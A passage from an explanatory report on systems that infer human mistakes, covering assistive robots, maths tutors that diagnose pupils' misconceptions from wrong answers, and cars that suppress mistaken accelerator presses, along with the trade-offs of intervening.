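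Other helpers infer something about the person as well as the task. *PARAssist* (2026) looks for patterns in the jobs people do themselves and the jobs they hand over. Someone who asks for help only with high shelves may have trouble reaching up, so when they later make a vague request, the robot can offer to do the parts that involve reaching. *More Than Irrational* (2025) infers how much a user can remember. A person who searches the same cupboard twice may have forgotten looking there, and a program that recognises this need not conclude that their goal has changed. The method inferred users' memory limits accurately, but only in simulation.

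### People who really make mistakes

The studies with real builders and household users measured average performance on assigned tasks. They did not separate out the moments when participants made mistakes, so they can't show whether the helpers corrected those mistakes or mainly shared the work.

Real mistakes are easy to find. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) recorded people thinking aloud as they played ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules players must discover. It counted 1,002 attempts that failed to achieve what the player intended across 144 recordings, or about seven per recording. Players recovered from 916 of them (91%) without a helper.

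In Horvitz's terms, this makes the gain from intervening smaller than you would expect from the number of failures. A helper that steps in after every failure will often save the person only a little time, and in a game about discovering rules it may take away their chance to learn. Intervention is worth more when a mistake is permanent, as with the wasted key, or takes a long time to repair.

The recordings also include 57 occasions when players had not worked out a level's goal. CLIPS, AssistanceZero and MindZero all assume that the person has a goal. If someone is still exploring, a helper may infer a goal that fits their moves and start working toward it, even though they never chose it.

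One way to limit this risk is to wait until the task is finished before offering suggestions. *The Invisible Mentor* (2025) describes a program that does this for spreadsheet work, analyzing screen recordings to suggest a more efficient method. Suggestions made at that point can't spoil the work if they are wrong, but they also come too late to prevent mistakes.

A player may also open the door to the red gem on purpose, perhaps to see what is behind it. The limited-planning model would treat this as a short-sighted attempt to get the gem, and a helper using it might fetch keys the player doesn't want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that helping people with apparently poor plans can reduce their autonomy, and call for their willing consent. A useful experiment would give people a puzzle with irreversible mistakes, ask some of them to explore instead of collecting a gem, and compare helpers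 based on the two models. It would measure how many keys the limited-planning helper saved and how often it hindered players who had made no mistake.

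## Mathematics tutors that diagnose misconceptions from wrong answers

The helpers for builders and household users try to complete a task, but a mathematics tutor has to teach a method, because a pupil can hand in a right answer without being able to work out the next one. The tutor has to infer what the pupil believes about the method, often from a wrong answer alone.

Suppose a pupil writes 52 − 37 = 25 instead of 15. She may be taking the smaller digit from the larger in each column, which gives 7 − 2 = 5 and 5 − 3 = 2. Or she may be borrowing ten for the right-hand column, so that 12 − 7 = 5, without reducing the 5 in the next column, which again gives 5 − 3 = 2. She needs to learn when to borrow in the first case, and where the borrowed ten comes from in the second.

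Another problem of the same kind may not show which rule the student is using, because the two rules give the same digit whenever the lower digit is five more than the upper one, as when 7 is below 2. The tutor should therefore choose a problem such as 63 − 29, where the rules give different answers.

| Problem | Right answer | Takes the smaller digit from the larger | Borrows without reducing the next column | Turns a zero into a nine but borrows nothing for it |
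|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 − 37 | 15 | 25 | 25 | 15 |
| 63 − 29 | 34 | 46 | 44 | 34 |
| 207 − 128 | 79 | 121 | 189 | 179 |

A pupil who follows the rule in the last column gets the first two problems right, so a test without zeros would not reveal her misconception.

### A library of wrong rules

Researchers at Bolt, Beranek and Newman, where Teitelman had written DWIM, collected such rules for a program called BUGGY. In *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (1977), Brown, Burton and colleagues describe a pupil's faulty method as the correct method with a small change, which they call a bug. They divide a skill such as subtraction into smaller procedures, replace one with a faulty version, and run the result to predict the pupil's answers.

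When a column added up to ten or more, one boy wrote down the digit he should have carried and dropped the other one. His teacher believed for much of the school year that his arithmetic errors were random, and Brown and colleagues thought so too until they noticed how many ones appeared in his answers. When a word problem required him to add 2,975 and 1,828, he set up the sum correctly but got 3,191 instead of 4,803. The teacher saw only the answer and concluded that he also had trouble with word problems.

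BUGGY's successor, DEBUGGY, searched for bugs in pupils' tests. *Repair Theory* (Brown and VanLehn, 1980) reports that the two systems had analysed the work of thousands of pupils by 1980. The researchers accepted a bug only if it could reproduce every answer on a test, including the exact digits of the wrong ones. Random errors would rarely meet this standard.

The subtraction library had grown to 89 bugs. Brown and VanLehn write that it accounted for a substantial number of pupils' errors and that new bugs were becoming rare, but this doesn't show what share of pupils DEBUGGY could diagnose.

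Pupils often had two or more bugs at once, which made the search harder because 89 bugs can form 3,916 pairs. Some pairs were also much more common than the frequencies of the individual bugs would suggest, so a diagnostic program could not treat the bugs as independent.

A bug library, like a robot arm's list of objects, can be incomplete, and a pupil whose bug isn't in it will get a wrong diagnosis or none.

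### How a gap in knowledge becomes a wrong rule

Brown and VanLehn called the library an ad hoc theory of bugs because it described pupils' wrong rules without explaining why those rules occurred. They tried to explain them with repair theory, which assumes that a pupil is missing part of the correct procedure. When she reaches a step she can't carry out, called an impasse, she improvises a repair and continues.

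They generated bugs by writing subtraction as a set of rules and deleting one rule at a time. Suppose a pupil lacks the rule for borrowing when the upper digit is too small. In 63 − 29, she gets stuck at 3 − 9. She might swap the digits and write 6, which gives 46. She might reason that taking nine from three leaves nothing, write 0 and get 40. Or she might give up.

The other bug in the opening example arises without a repair. If a pupil lacks only the rule for reducing the next column, she never reaches a step she can't carry out. She adds ten to the 3, takes away 9, and gets 44 without noticing a problem.

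Some repairs would produce absurd methods that no pupil uses, so the theory also includes "critics". These are rules that a pupil may have picked up from worked examples, such as not leaving a gap in the middle of an answer. A repair that breaks one of these rules does not become a bug. But the rule against gaps also blocked a bug that real pupils had shown, in which they leave a column blank when they should borrow.

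The theory generated 33 procedures. Of these, 21 were known bugs, one was a correct method, and 10 had not yet appeared in pupils' work. Experts considered the remaining one impossible, because it has a pupil borrow perfectly, even across zeros, but answer only the right-hand column. When the researchers first tested the theory, in September 1979, only 16 of the 33 were known bugs. They found more of the predicted bugs over the next three months, which supported the theory.

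However, the theory accounted for only 21 of the 89 bugs in the library, or 24%. An extension that allowed more kinds of impasse raised the count to 43. Brown and VanLehn left the extension out of the theory because they had chosen its extra conditions to fit the known bugs, so the better fit explained little.

### Bugs that change between tests

A diagnosis is useful only if the pupil still has the same bug when the tutor acts on it. Brown and VanLehn describe pupils who consistently followed one bug on a test and a different bug on another test a few days later, which they call bug migration. It surprised them because they had thought of bugs as being like errors in a computer program, which remain until someone fixes them.

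According to repair theory, a pupil's errors can change from day to day because she repairs the same gap in her knowledge differently each time. She may swap the digits on Monday and write zeros on Thursday. Some pupils changed repairs during a test. DEBUGGY could not diagnose them because no single bug fitted all their answers, but the researchers identified a few of these pupils by examining tests by hand.

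The 1980 paper's evidence for migration, in which pupils shift from one bug to another, was anecdotal, and the researchers were still running a pilot experiment. They had also found pupils who showed the same bug several months apart. *Repair Theory (K. VanLehn)*, a summary of the theory, quotes a 1990 passage in which VanLehn still held that pupils shift among bugs.

If the explanation is right, a tutor should teach the missing step instead of correcting the pupil's latest workaround, because a pupil who stops swapping digits but still can't borrow will find another workaround.

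### Following a pupil's steps

A program given only the final answer has to infer the pupil's whole chain of reasoning. Model tracing makes this easier by checking each step as the pupil enters it. The tutor has rules for correct steps and for common wrong ones. It looks for a rule that would produce the pupil's step, then does nothing, gives a hint, or displays a message about the error.

A pupil solving 5x = 2(x + 6) who multiplies only the first term in the brackets writes 5x = 2x + 6 and gets x = 2 instead of x = 4. A tutor that sees this intermediate step can match it to the wrong rule and respond before the pupil goes further, whereas a tutor that sees only the final answer would have to consider many possible errors.

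Cognitive Tutors, a family of programs developed from research at Carnegie Mellon University, use this method. Its usual drawback is that someone has to write the rules in advance for every kind of problem.

In programming, too, the same error can come from different plans. Suppose a student has to average a series of numbers, with 99999 entered after the last one to mark the end. Her program keeps reading a number and adding it to the total until it has read 99999, so it adds 99999 as well and the total is far too large. She may have planned to check each number before adding it and left out the check. Or she may have planned to add the current number and then read the next one, in which case she reversed the two steps and forgot to read the first number before the loop.

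PROUST, a program from the 1980s, was designed to recover the plans behind beginners' code. It started with a description of what the student's program should do and a library of common ways to do it, with the bugs associated with each. It then searched for the most likely match between the goals, the plans and the code. The diagnosis therefore included an explanation of what the student had been trying to do.

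Researchers who classified the bugs in 204 beginners' programs by hand had expected the task to be straightforward, but they found that they could not identify a bug uniquely without considering what the student had intended.

### Inferring a misconception from how someone solves equations

Model tracing matches one step at a time, and a single wrong step may be a slip. Rafferty, Jansen and Griffiths (2020), in *Assessing Mathematics Misunderstandings via Bayesian Inverse Planning*, combine evidence from many steps. Their model treats solving an equation as a plan and asks what the person must understand or misunderstand to have chosen those steps. In a simplified form,

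P(θ | steps) ∝ P(θ) × P(s₁ | e₁, θ) × … × P(sₙ | eₙ, θ)

Here θ represents the person's skills and misconceptions, e is the equation before a step, and s is the step they took. The model assumes that people tend to choose sensible steps given what they believe about algebra, with some randomness, so both the order of their steps and their errors are evidence about θ.

Suppose 20% of pupils believe that the number outside brackets multiplies only the first term. They make that error 90% of the time, and other pupils make it 5% of the time as a slip. After one such error, the probability that the pupil has the misconception rises from 20% to 82%. If she makes the same error on the next question, it rises to 99%. If she instead answers that question correctly, it falls to 32%, and the tutor should probably treat the first error as a slip.

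In two experiments, Rafferty and colleagues found that the model could interpret people's solutions and that its assessments agreed with those of experienced teachers. This is stronger evidence than a good fit to simulated pupils. But the model depends on a list of possible misconceptions and on people writing down their steps.

### Diagnosis with language models

A language model can describe a student's error without relying on a predefined list of misconceptions. But a tutoring platform usually has to match that description to a standard label to track or address the misconception. In 2024 the British mathematics platform Eedi supported a contest on the data-science site Kaggle in which entrants matched wrong answers to multiple-choice questions with the misconceptions behind them.

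Eedi's researchers later worked with conversations instead of answers alone. In *Misconception Diagnosis From Student-Tutor Dialogue* (2026), Mitton, Bhattacharyya and colleagues argue that an answer to a multiple-choice question can't show whether a pupil guessed or made a slip. They report that programs that predict pupils' wrong choices from past answers often reach only 65 to 70% accuracy.

The system first uses a language model to read the question, the pupil's answer and the conversation with a human tutor, and write a short guess at the misconception. A smaller model then converts the guess and all the standard misconception labels into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and retrieves the labels closest to the guess. Finally, another language model reranks these labels, and the system chooses the top one.

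The researchers used 922 conversations in which human tutors had judged a particular misconception likely or certain. The conversations covered 546 misconceptions, most of which occurred only once. None of the misconceptions in the test set appeared in training, so a system could not succeed by memorising common labels.

Dividing the task into stages helped. Claude Sonnet 4.5, when given all 546 labels and asked to choose directly, was worse than simple keyword matching at ranking the right label first. The best system used Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, with extra training for the first and last stages. Reranking also helped Claude, moving the right label into first place in 73 of the 229 cases it reranked.

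One of their examples has the same problem as 52 − 37. A pupil answered that 7² is 14. The human tutor labelled the mistake as confusing squaring with doubling, and the system labelled it as multiplying the base by the exponent. Both rules give 14. The tutor could have told them apart by asking for 7³, because a pupil who always doubles would say 14 again and one who multiplies by the exponent would say 21. But the conversation moved on to 7 × 7, so we can't tell which label was right.

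Two diagnoses can also be worded similarly but describe different mathematical errors. In one case the system concluded that the pupil had taken a percentage of the new value instead of the original, while the tutor had labelled the error as a belief that an equal percentage decrease reverses a percentage increase. Both concern percentage changes, but a pupil with the second misconception needs to see that 100 rises by 20% to 120 and then falls by 20% to 96.

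*MisconceptDialogue* (Lee, Woo and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 220 examples of 55 algebra misconceptions, comparing asking a model directly with the three-stage method.

| Model | Right diagnosis when asked directly | Right diagnosis with three stages |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 7.7% | 25.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1% | 33.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 35.9% | 37.7% |
| Phi-4 | 43.6% | 47.7% |
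| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.5% | 51.8% |

These results are far better than chance (about 2%), but even the best model was wrong almost half the time. The method helped the weakest model most and slightly hurt the strongest. The models are much smaller than the leading systems of 2026, so the results are weak evidence of what those systems could do.

A model can also detect a mistake without being able to diagnose it. Of the five models, Mistral-7B was the best at judging whether a response contained a mistake when the test included correct responses, but the worst at diagnosing mistakes.

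Language models' mistakes partly match those of pupils. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk, 2025) compared models with pupils on 3,202 four-option questions, about a quarter of them in mathematics. When the models were wrong, they chose the pupils' most common wrong answer about 50% to 59% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. This overlap could help a tutor anticipate common errors, but it doesn't show that the model can identify why pupils make them.

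Final answers alone may not be enough to teach a model students' misconceptions. In *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained three models on artificial solutions to equations, each containing a known wrong rule. The models learned to reproduce the rules when the training data included every step, but not when it contained only final answers, however much data they received. The researchers point out that school assessments usually record only final answers.

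### Whether a diagnosis helps the pupil learn

Diagnosing a pupil's misconception is worthwhile only if it helps the tutor teach better. Sleeman, Kelly and colleagues tested this in *Studies of Diagnosis and Remediation with High School Algebra Students* (1989). They gave some pupils help aimed at their particular errors and showed others the correct method again. Both approaches worked better than no tutoring, but help aimed at the errors worked no better than reteaching.

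This result seriously challenged tutors built around bug libraries, because a tutor can reteach a method without diagnosing the error. Repair theory suggests one reason. If a pupil keeps patching the same gap in her knowledge in different ways, an explanation of last week's error may be out of date, while reteaching the method fills the gap. Reteaching may also help the pupil see her error without anyone pointing it out.

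Despite this result, diagnosis may still help in some subjects. A misconception about what a fraction is, for example, may survive another demonstration of how to add fractions. Rafferty and colleagues also found in a third experiment that guidance based on their model's assessment led to greater learning. Their model combines evidence from many steps, so its diagnoses may be less affected by slips and short-lived bugs.

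Liu and colleagues go further, stating that teaching aimed at misconceptions produces larger gains than repeating the correct procedure. But they cite only Brown and Burton's 1978 paper on BUGGY, which is about diagnosing errors. The 1989 studies are better evidence because they compared the two kinds of teaching directly.

Lee and colleagues ran a similar comparison with language models as tutors. GPT-5-mini played a student with a given misconception. After each conversation, the student attempted a problem that had not come up during the tutoring. Before any tutoring, it succeeded only 6.6% of the time.

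Some tutors received the right diagnosis, some a deliberately wrong one, and some none. The students succeeded in 76.6% of cases after tutoring with the right diagnosis, 80.8% with the wrong one and 78.5% with none. The differences were not statistically significant.

Simulation allows researchers to test wrong diagnoses, which would be unethical to give real pupils on purpose, but it also makes the result hard to interpret. The tutors may have ignored the diagnosis, or the simulated student may have recovered after any sensible explanation, even one that didn't address the misconception. The wrong diagnosis was also of the same broad type as the right one, and the study could have missed a benefit of about 5 percentage points. The result is a reason to doubt that these tutors use a diagnosis well, but it is weaker evidence that diagnosis doesn't matter.

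### How scoring changes the success rate

Those success rates also depend on how a language model judged the student's work. In a larger set of 2,250 conversations, Lee and colleagues scored the same attempts at the new problem in several ways. They also asked three people to judge 100 of the clearer conversations.

| How the attempt was scored | Success in all 2,250 conversations | Success in the 100 clearer conversations |
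|---|---|---|
| Exact match with the expected answer | 42.1% | 52% |
| Matching number, with some tolerance | 45.8% | – |
| Judged by GPT-5-mini | 81.3% | 89% |
| Judged by Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.4% | 85% |
| Judged by Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 78.2% | 88% |
| Majority of three people | – | 88% |

Exact matching and GPT-5-mini's judgement differed by 39.2 percentage points on the same attempts at the same problem, so the gap does not mean that students seemed to understand during tutoring and then failed a separate test.

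In 949 conversations, the judge accepted an attempt that exact matching had rejected. In 222 of these, the student had the right number but wrote it in a different form. In the other 727, the scoring program didn't find the right number, and the judge gave credit for the reasoning or for an answer worded differently.

People and the language models gave similar scores, which suggests that exact matching was much too strict. The human raters agreed with one another only moderately, though. They were also judging whether the student seemed to understand, and a student who can explain a method but can't finish a problem with it still has more to learn.

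The scoring method can also change which tutoring seems to work. When GPT-5-mini did the scoring, tutoring appeared more successful for conceptual misconceptions (90%) than for factual ones (73%). Under exact matching, that difference almost disappeared.

### Trials with real pupils

Tests with simulated students can't show whether people learn from language-model tutors, but recent trials give some evidence that they do. Lee and colleagues cite a 2025 randomized trial by Vanzo and colleagues in which tutoring with GPT-4 improved engagement and learning. The students were learning English, however, so the trial provides little evidence about mathematical misconceptions.

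In another trial in 2025, Google and Eedi tutored 165 pupils at British secondary schools in mathematics by text chat. Human tutors wrote the messages to some pupils. For others, Google's LearnLM model drafted the messages and a human tutor checked each one before sending it. Pupils tutored with LearnLM solved 66.2% of new problems on later topics, compared with 60.7% for those tutored by humans alone.

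This is encouraging, but the researchers described the trial as exploratory, and human tutors could correct the model's mistakes before pupils saw them. Both trials support language-model tutoring in general, but neither compared tutoring with and without a diagnosis, so the question that Sleeman and colleagues asked in 1989 remains open for language-model tutors.

### Why the tutor should leave the answer wrong

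Changing "thew" to "the" gives a writer what she wanted, but changing a pupil's subtraction answer from 46 to 34 doesn't stop the pupil from taking the smaller digit from the larger in each column, so the pupil will get the next problem wrong. In Horvitz's terms, the gain from the correction is close to zero even when the tutor is certain, so no level of confidence justifies it.

A correction can also do harm by removing the pupil's reason to think. LearnLab, a learning-research centre, describes an impasse in which a tutor marks a step wrong and the pupil doesn't know how to fix it. Such impasses are important in theories of learning, partly because they may prompt pupils to look for the knowledge they lack.

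In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues tested how easy access to answers affected nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. Pupils who practised with an ordinary chat version of GPT-4 did 48% better on the practice problems than pupils without it, but 17% worse on an exam that everyone then took without help. A second version, which gave hints prepared by teachers and didn't give away the answer, largely avoided this harm.

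A tutor has several better choices than replacing the answer. It can mark a step as wrong and let the pupil look for the error, which is often enough if the error was a slip. If she can't find it, the tutor can give a hint, then explain the rule she has misunderstood. If it has two plausible diagnoses, it can set a problem that separates them, such as 63 − 29. This takes the pupil less than a minute and gives her more practice even if the first diagnosis was right.

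There are exceptions. A pupil learning to solve equations may write 7 × 8 = 54 halfway through a long solution. Correcting the multiplication lets her continue with the part she is trying to learn. The tutor should still show her the change, in case the error was more than a slip.

### When the pupil's method is unusual but right

A tutor that checks pupils' work against one fixed method can mistake another valid method for an error. To borrow across the zero in 207 − 128, for example, a pupil can change the zero directly to a nine. Brown and VanLehn say schools most often teach pupils to change it to a ten first and later reduce it to nine. A tutor whose rules include only the first method would mark the ten as wrong.

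The ten could also be the start of a real error. A pupil who never reduces it to nine gets 89 instead of 79. So far, that pupil has written the same thing as one who will reduce it, so the tutor should wait for the next step before it decides.

Interrupting too early can do more harm here than in most of the earlier cases. Someone whose phone changes a friend's name knows the phone is wrong, but a pupil has less reason to trust her own judgement over a tutor's and may abandon a method that works. The tutor may then treat her confusion as further evidence of a misconception.

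For equations, a tutor can avoid many of these false corrections by checking whether a step preserves the solution. A pupil solving 5x = 2(x + 6) might first halve both sides to get 2.5x = x + 6. A tutor whose rules cover only expanding the brackets would not recognise this step, but the solution is still x = 4, so the step is valid. If another pupil writes 5x = 2x + 6, the solution changes to x = 2, so the step is wrong and the tutor needs to diagnose the mistake.

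A language model is more flexible than a fixed set of rules, but it can still mistake correct responses for wrong ones. Lee and colleagues tested their five models on a collection of tutoring conversations in which three-quarters of the responses were correct. On average, the models recognised 44% of the correct ones when given only the final response, and just 20% when given the whole conversation.

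With the extra context, the models had become more likely to call any response wrong. This raised their scores on two other collections, which contained only incorrect responses, so the context had appeared to help there.

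## Cars that treat an accelerator press as a mistake

A tutor that is unsure about a pupil's error can wait for her next step, but a car has much less time. Suppose a driver parked 1.5 metres from a shop window presses the accelerator when he means to brake. If the car accelerates at 3 metres per second squared, it reaches the glass in one second. Engineers call pressing the wrong pedal "pedal misapplication", and several manufacturers sell cars that suppress an accelerator press when it looks like a mistake.

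### How often drivers press the wrong pedal

A driver's foot can slide off the brake onto the accelerator, or press both pedals at once. Most such mistakes happen at very low speeds, such as while parking, according to Gardner Business Media's *NHTSA Safety Advisory Targets "Pedal Error"*. They are slips, since the driver knows which pedal is which. A driver who believes his foot is on the brake may press harder when the car surges forward.

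*Pedal Application Errors* (Lococo, Staplin and colleagues, 2012), a study for the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), drew on crash databases, news reports and individual cases. These included more than 2,400 crashes in North Carolina and nearly 900 news reports, according to Claims Journal (2012). Drivers under 20 and over 76 had more pedal-error crashes than other age groups. Nearly two-thirds of the drivers in these crashes were women, although men make up about 60% of drivers in crashes of all kinds.

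The Los Angeles Times (2012) reported that NHTSA had suggested shorter drivers may fit their cars less well. This is plausible, but NHTSA's *Older Drivers' Foot Movements* (2017) acknowledged that the earlier study had limited information about drivers' medical conditions, physique or fit in their vehicles.

One estimate puts the US total at 16,000 crashes a year. According to Shouse Law Group, a law firm, the estimate scales up North Carolina's figure of about 480 a year. The state has roughly 3% of the US population, so the arithmetic is reasonable. But the count includes only crashes that police recorded and in which the driver admitted the error, so the true number is probably higher.

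In Japan, older drivers are eight times more likely than others to press the wrong pedal, according to a UN press release that IEU Monitoring (2024) reprinted. The release does not define "older" or explain whether the comparison adjusts for how far each group drives.

In 2003, an elderly driver pressed the accelerator instead of the brake and crashed at a farmers' market in Santa Monica, California, killing 10 people and injuring 63, according to the Los Angeles Times.

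### Looking for an obstacle

The older systems check whether something is in the way. In 2012 Toyota introduced Intelligent Clearance Sonar, which suppresses acceleration and applies the brakes when it detects an obstacle such as a wall or glass. Drivers rarely mean to accelerate hard into a wall, so the obstacle is strong evidence that the press was a mistake.

This method fails when the nearest obstacle is beyond the sensors' range. A driver moving slowly through an empty part of a car park may have 20 metres to gather speed before reaching a pedestrian.

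### Looking for a reason to accelerate

To cover such cases, Toyota (2020) developed a second system that can act without detecting an obstacle. Its engineers studied accidents in which drivers had mistakenly pressed the accelerator all the way down, and compared them with data from Toyota's internet-connected cars. They excluded cases where drivers had a reason to accelerate hard, such as turning right, which in Japan means crossing oncoming traffic, or setting off after a brief stop.

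A hypothetical example shows why a car should check for signs of deliberate acceleration before it blocks a press. Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 hard presses at low speed are mistakes. A car that blocked every hard press would be wrong 99.9% of the time. Now suppose the check rules out 9,980 of the 9,990 intended presses, but also three of the 10 mistakes. Seven of the remaining 17 presses are mistakes. The probability that a press is a mistake has risen from 0.1% to 41%, but the car now misses three mistakes.

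Honda's technical description, *Unintended Acceleration Mitigation*, lists the main conditions under which the system acts on an accelerator press. The press must be sudden and firm, the car must be stopped or moving at about 30 km/h or less, and at least two seconds must have passed since the driver released the brake. The system does not act at higher speeds, because the driver may be overtaking. It also does not act if the driver is turning with the indicator on or climbing a steep enough slope.

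Toyota's retrofit version uses similar evidence. The Drive's *Toyota Is Doing Everything It Can to Save Your Grandparents* reports that the system does not intervene when the indicator is on, within two seconds of the driver releasing the brake, or when the car accelerates from a stop somewhere other than a car park.

The brake condition probably works because a driver who has just released the brake often wants to set off, while one who has been rolling slowly for several seconds is more likely to need the brake next. But Honda's rule would also allow the press if a driver released the brake, found the car moving faster than he expected, and hit the accelerator by mistake a second later.

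Japan's transport ministry, MLIT, used almost this sequence to test retrofit devices that have no obstacle sensor. Under its 2020 certification rules, *Additional Call for Individual Certification of Sudden-Start Suppression Devices*, the car sits on rollers with an imaginary collision point one metre ahead. A test driver moves quickly from the brake to the accelerator and holds the accelerator fully down. A device with a two-second exemption would not intervene. Honda's factory-fitted system was not subject to this test, but the conflict shows that the same foot movement can suggest either a mistake or a normal start.

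### What the car does, and how the driver can object

When Honda's system detects a mistake, it limits the car to creep speed, the slow roll of an automatic car with no pedal pressed. It sounds a warning and displays a message to release the accelerator. If the driver keeps pressing, the car accelerates only gradually, to about 30 km/h. If the car detects a collision risk during this time, a separate system applies the brakes.

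Limiting the speed is close to filtering, because the car withholds most of the acceleration that pressing the pedal would normally produce. Braking is closer to correction, because the car does what the driver probably meant to do.

A driver can partly override the system by continuing to press the accelerator, but continued pressure is poor evidence that he means to accelerate. On the ForceType keyboard, people pressed harder to mark a letter as deliberate. A driver who thinks he is braking may also press harder, to stop the car. Honda's compromise lets a driver who keeps pressing move away slowly, so that one who has pressed the wrong pedal has time to notice the warning.

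A better override is an action that someone trying to brake would be unlikely to take. Using the indicator partly qualifies, although Honda presents it as a sign that the driver is turning, and few drivers would think of it in an emergency. MLIT's 2020 rules required retrofit devices with active suppression to have an off switch or something similar.

Drivers can also choose in advance whether to have this protection. Toyota's Plus Support, the factory-fitted version of its newer system, starts only when someone unlocks the car with a special key, which cost from 13,200 yen at launch. Honda dealers instead register one or both of the car's standard keys for a fee. If only one is registered, a nervous driver can have the protection while another person drives without it, as long as each uses the right key.

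### What UN Regulation No. 175 requires

Japan proposed an international standard in 2022. UN Regulation No. 175, on "Acceleration Control for Pedal Error", is dated 13 November 2024 and entered into force on 23 June 2025 (United Nations, 2024). It requires cars to detect obstacles, so a system that relies only on the driver's pedal movements might not meet it.

In the original test, which MLIT describes in *Overview of the International Standard for Acceleration Control for Pedal Error*, the car stands still 1 or 1.5 metres from an obstacle and the driver presses the accelerator all the way down. To pass, the car must either avoid the obstacle or hit it at no more than 8 km/h and at least 30% slower than it would be travelling at that point without the obstacle.

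A car that accelerates at 3 metres per second squared would normally reach 10.8 km/h after 1.5 metres. The 30% rule lowers the limit to about 7.6 km/h. A more powerful car might reach 14 km/h, in which case the 8 km/h limit is stricter. Reducing speed by 30% roughly halves the impact energy, so even a car that barely passes should do much less damage.

The original standard covers passenger cars with automatic transmissions. UN officials chose this scope partly because crash data from Japan and Britain linked pedal errors to automatics more often than to manuals. Japan applies the standard to new models from September 2028, with an extra year for imports.

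A stricter version followed, which MLIT announced in *Strengthening the Standards for Acceleration Control for Pedal Error* (2026):

| | First version | Amended version |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles, automatic only | Passenger cars with fewer than 10 seats | The same cars, and goods vehicles up to 3.5 tonnes |
| Obstacles | Vehicles and walls | Vehicles, walls and pedestrians |
| Starting condition | Stopped | Stopped or creeping |
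| New models in Japan | September 2028 | September 2030 |
| Models already in production | – | September 2032 |

The creeping test is easier to pass in one respect. According to MLIT's *Acceleration Control for Pedal Error (UN-R175)* (2025), a creeping car may hit the obstacle as long as it has stopped accelerating by the moment of impact. A car that meets the standard could therefore hit a pedestrian at creep speed.

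Neither version tests a wrong press at higher speeds. MLIT's car-assessment programme is developing a test for moving cars, because *Developing Test Methods for Acceleration Control for Pedal Error While Driving* found that wrong-pedal crashes in moving cars occur across a wide range of speeds and appear to cause large social losses. The programme plans to start rating cars on this test in the 2027 financial year at the earliest.

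Other countries are following Japan. South Korea plans to require similar devices in new cars from 2029, matching the technical level of the UN standard, according to Asia Business Daily. South Korea's certification standards for retrofit devices took effect in August 2026 (Financial News, *Certification Standards for Pedal Misapplication Prevention Devices Take Effect on August 27*, 2026).

### The law on overrides and false activation

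MLIT's summaries of Regulation No. 175 cover driver override briefly. The regulation allows the function to be off, requires a display that shows the driver when it is off, and sets conditions for it to come back on. The car must also give a visual warning. The summaries list no test in which a car must accelerate when the driver presses the pedal deliberately, and no limit on how often it may block a deliberate press.

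The 2020 rules for retrofit devices dealt with false activation more directly. If a device had no obstacle sensor, its maker had to account for normal driving and prevent the device from suppressing acceleration unexpectedly "as far as possible". This is a sensible aim, but that wording sets no error rate that an inspector could check.

Japan will also check pedal-error systems for faults. MLIT's *Expanding the Devices Covered by OBD Inspection* (2025) adds them to the country's electronic vehicle inspection from September 2031, for models introduced from September 2028. According to the ministry's draft amendments to the vehicle safety standards (2025), the wider inspection is meant to prevent accidents caused by broken devices that fail to act or act wrongly. An inspection that can find a broken sensor still won't reveal that a working system has misread the driver.

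### Whether the systems prevent crashes

Toyota says its obstacle-sensing system helps prevent roughly 70% of potential accidents from pedal misapplication. The figure is encouraging because the system had been on the road for eight years, but Toyota published no study design with it. "Potential accidents" might mean recorded crashes, simulated ones or occasions when the system intervened. Without a comparison group, we can't know how many drivers would have corrected themselves in time.

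The figure also applies only to the sonar, not to the newer system that assesses the press itself, and it excludes deliberate presses that the sonar blocked.

A better study would compare crash rates for similar cars with and without the equipment, adjusting for drivers' ages and mileage. Japan has plenty of equipped cars to study, since about 90% of new cars there had such a device by 2022, according to Asia Business Daily's *"Please Take Your Foot Off the Accelerator" Warning*. The special keys would make the comparison harder. Toyota markets its key to people worried about their driving, who may crash more often than other owners even if the system helps them.

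Research on the systems was continuing in 2026. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 175* lists working papers from that March about research questions, tests by Transport Canada and a driving-simulator experiment.

### A hard press on a railway crossing

Suppose a driver follows a queue onto a level crossing and the car in front stops, leaving her on the rails as the barriers come down and a train approaches. She can only move forward by accelerating hard and pushing the other car out of the way. To an obstacle sensor, this looks like the mistake in the UN test, a full press from a standstill with a vehicle 1 metre ahead. If the system is on, it may stop her from moving at all.

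The car's response is less predictable if the only obstacle is a barrier arm that would give way. The UN tests use vehicles, walls and pedestrians, so they don't establish how a car will respond to a thin pole. Honda's pedal-based system would let the driver accelerate if she had released the brake within the past two seconds. If she had been creeping for longer, it would treat the accelerator press as a mistake.

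The delay could matter. Suppose she is creeping at 6 km/h and has 12 metres left to clear the rails. She would need about 2.3 seconds if the car responded immediately and accelerated at 3 metres per second squared, 4.4 seconds if it accelerated at 0.5, and 7.2 seconds if it stayed at creep speed. (Honda does not publish the rate of its gradual acceleration, so these figures are only illustrative.) She would escape a train 15 seconds away in all three cases, but a train 4 seconds away only in the first. If the car also detects the arm as a collision risk, it may brake and leave her on the rails.

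| Situation | Harm from blocking a deliberate press | Harm from allowing a mistaken one |
|---|---|---|
| Parked in front of a shop | A short delay | The car may go through the window and hit people inside |
| Crossing oncoming traffic | The car may be left in the path of another vehicle | The car may hit someone beyond the junction |
| On a railway crossing | The train may hit the car | The car may hit a barrier, vehicle or person ahead |

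Horvitz's threshold differs greatly between the first and last rows. If blocking a mistaken press outside the shop does 50 units of good and blocking a deliberate one does 1 unit of harm, the car should intervene whenever the probability of a mistake is above about 2%. If the good on the crossing is also 50 but the harm is 5,000, the threshold is 99%.

A car that uses the same rule in both places can still do more good than harm. If it blocks 1,000 presses and half are mistakes, blocking those 500 mistakes gains 25,000 on this scale. If one of the 500 deliberate presses is on the crossing and blocking the others only causes short delays, the loss is 5,499. The net gain doesn't help the driver on the crossing. A map or camera could let the car recognise a crossing and relax its rule there, but a driver who pressed the wrong pedal while stopping short of the rails would then lose the protection.

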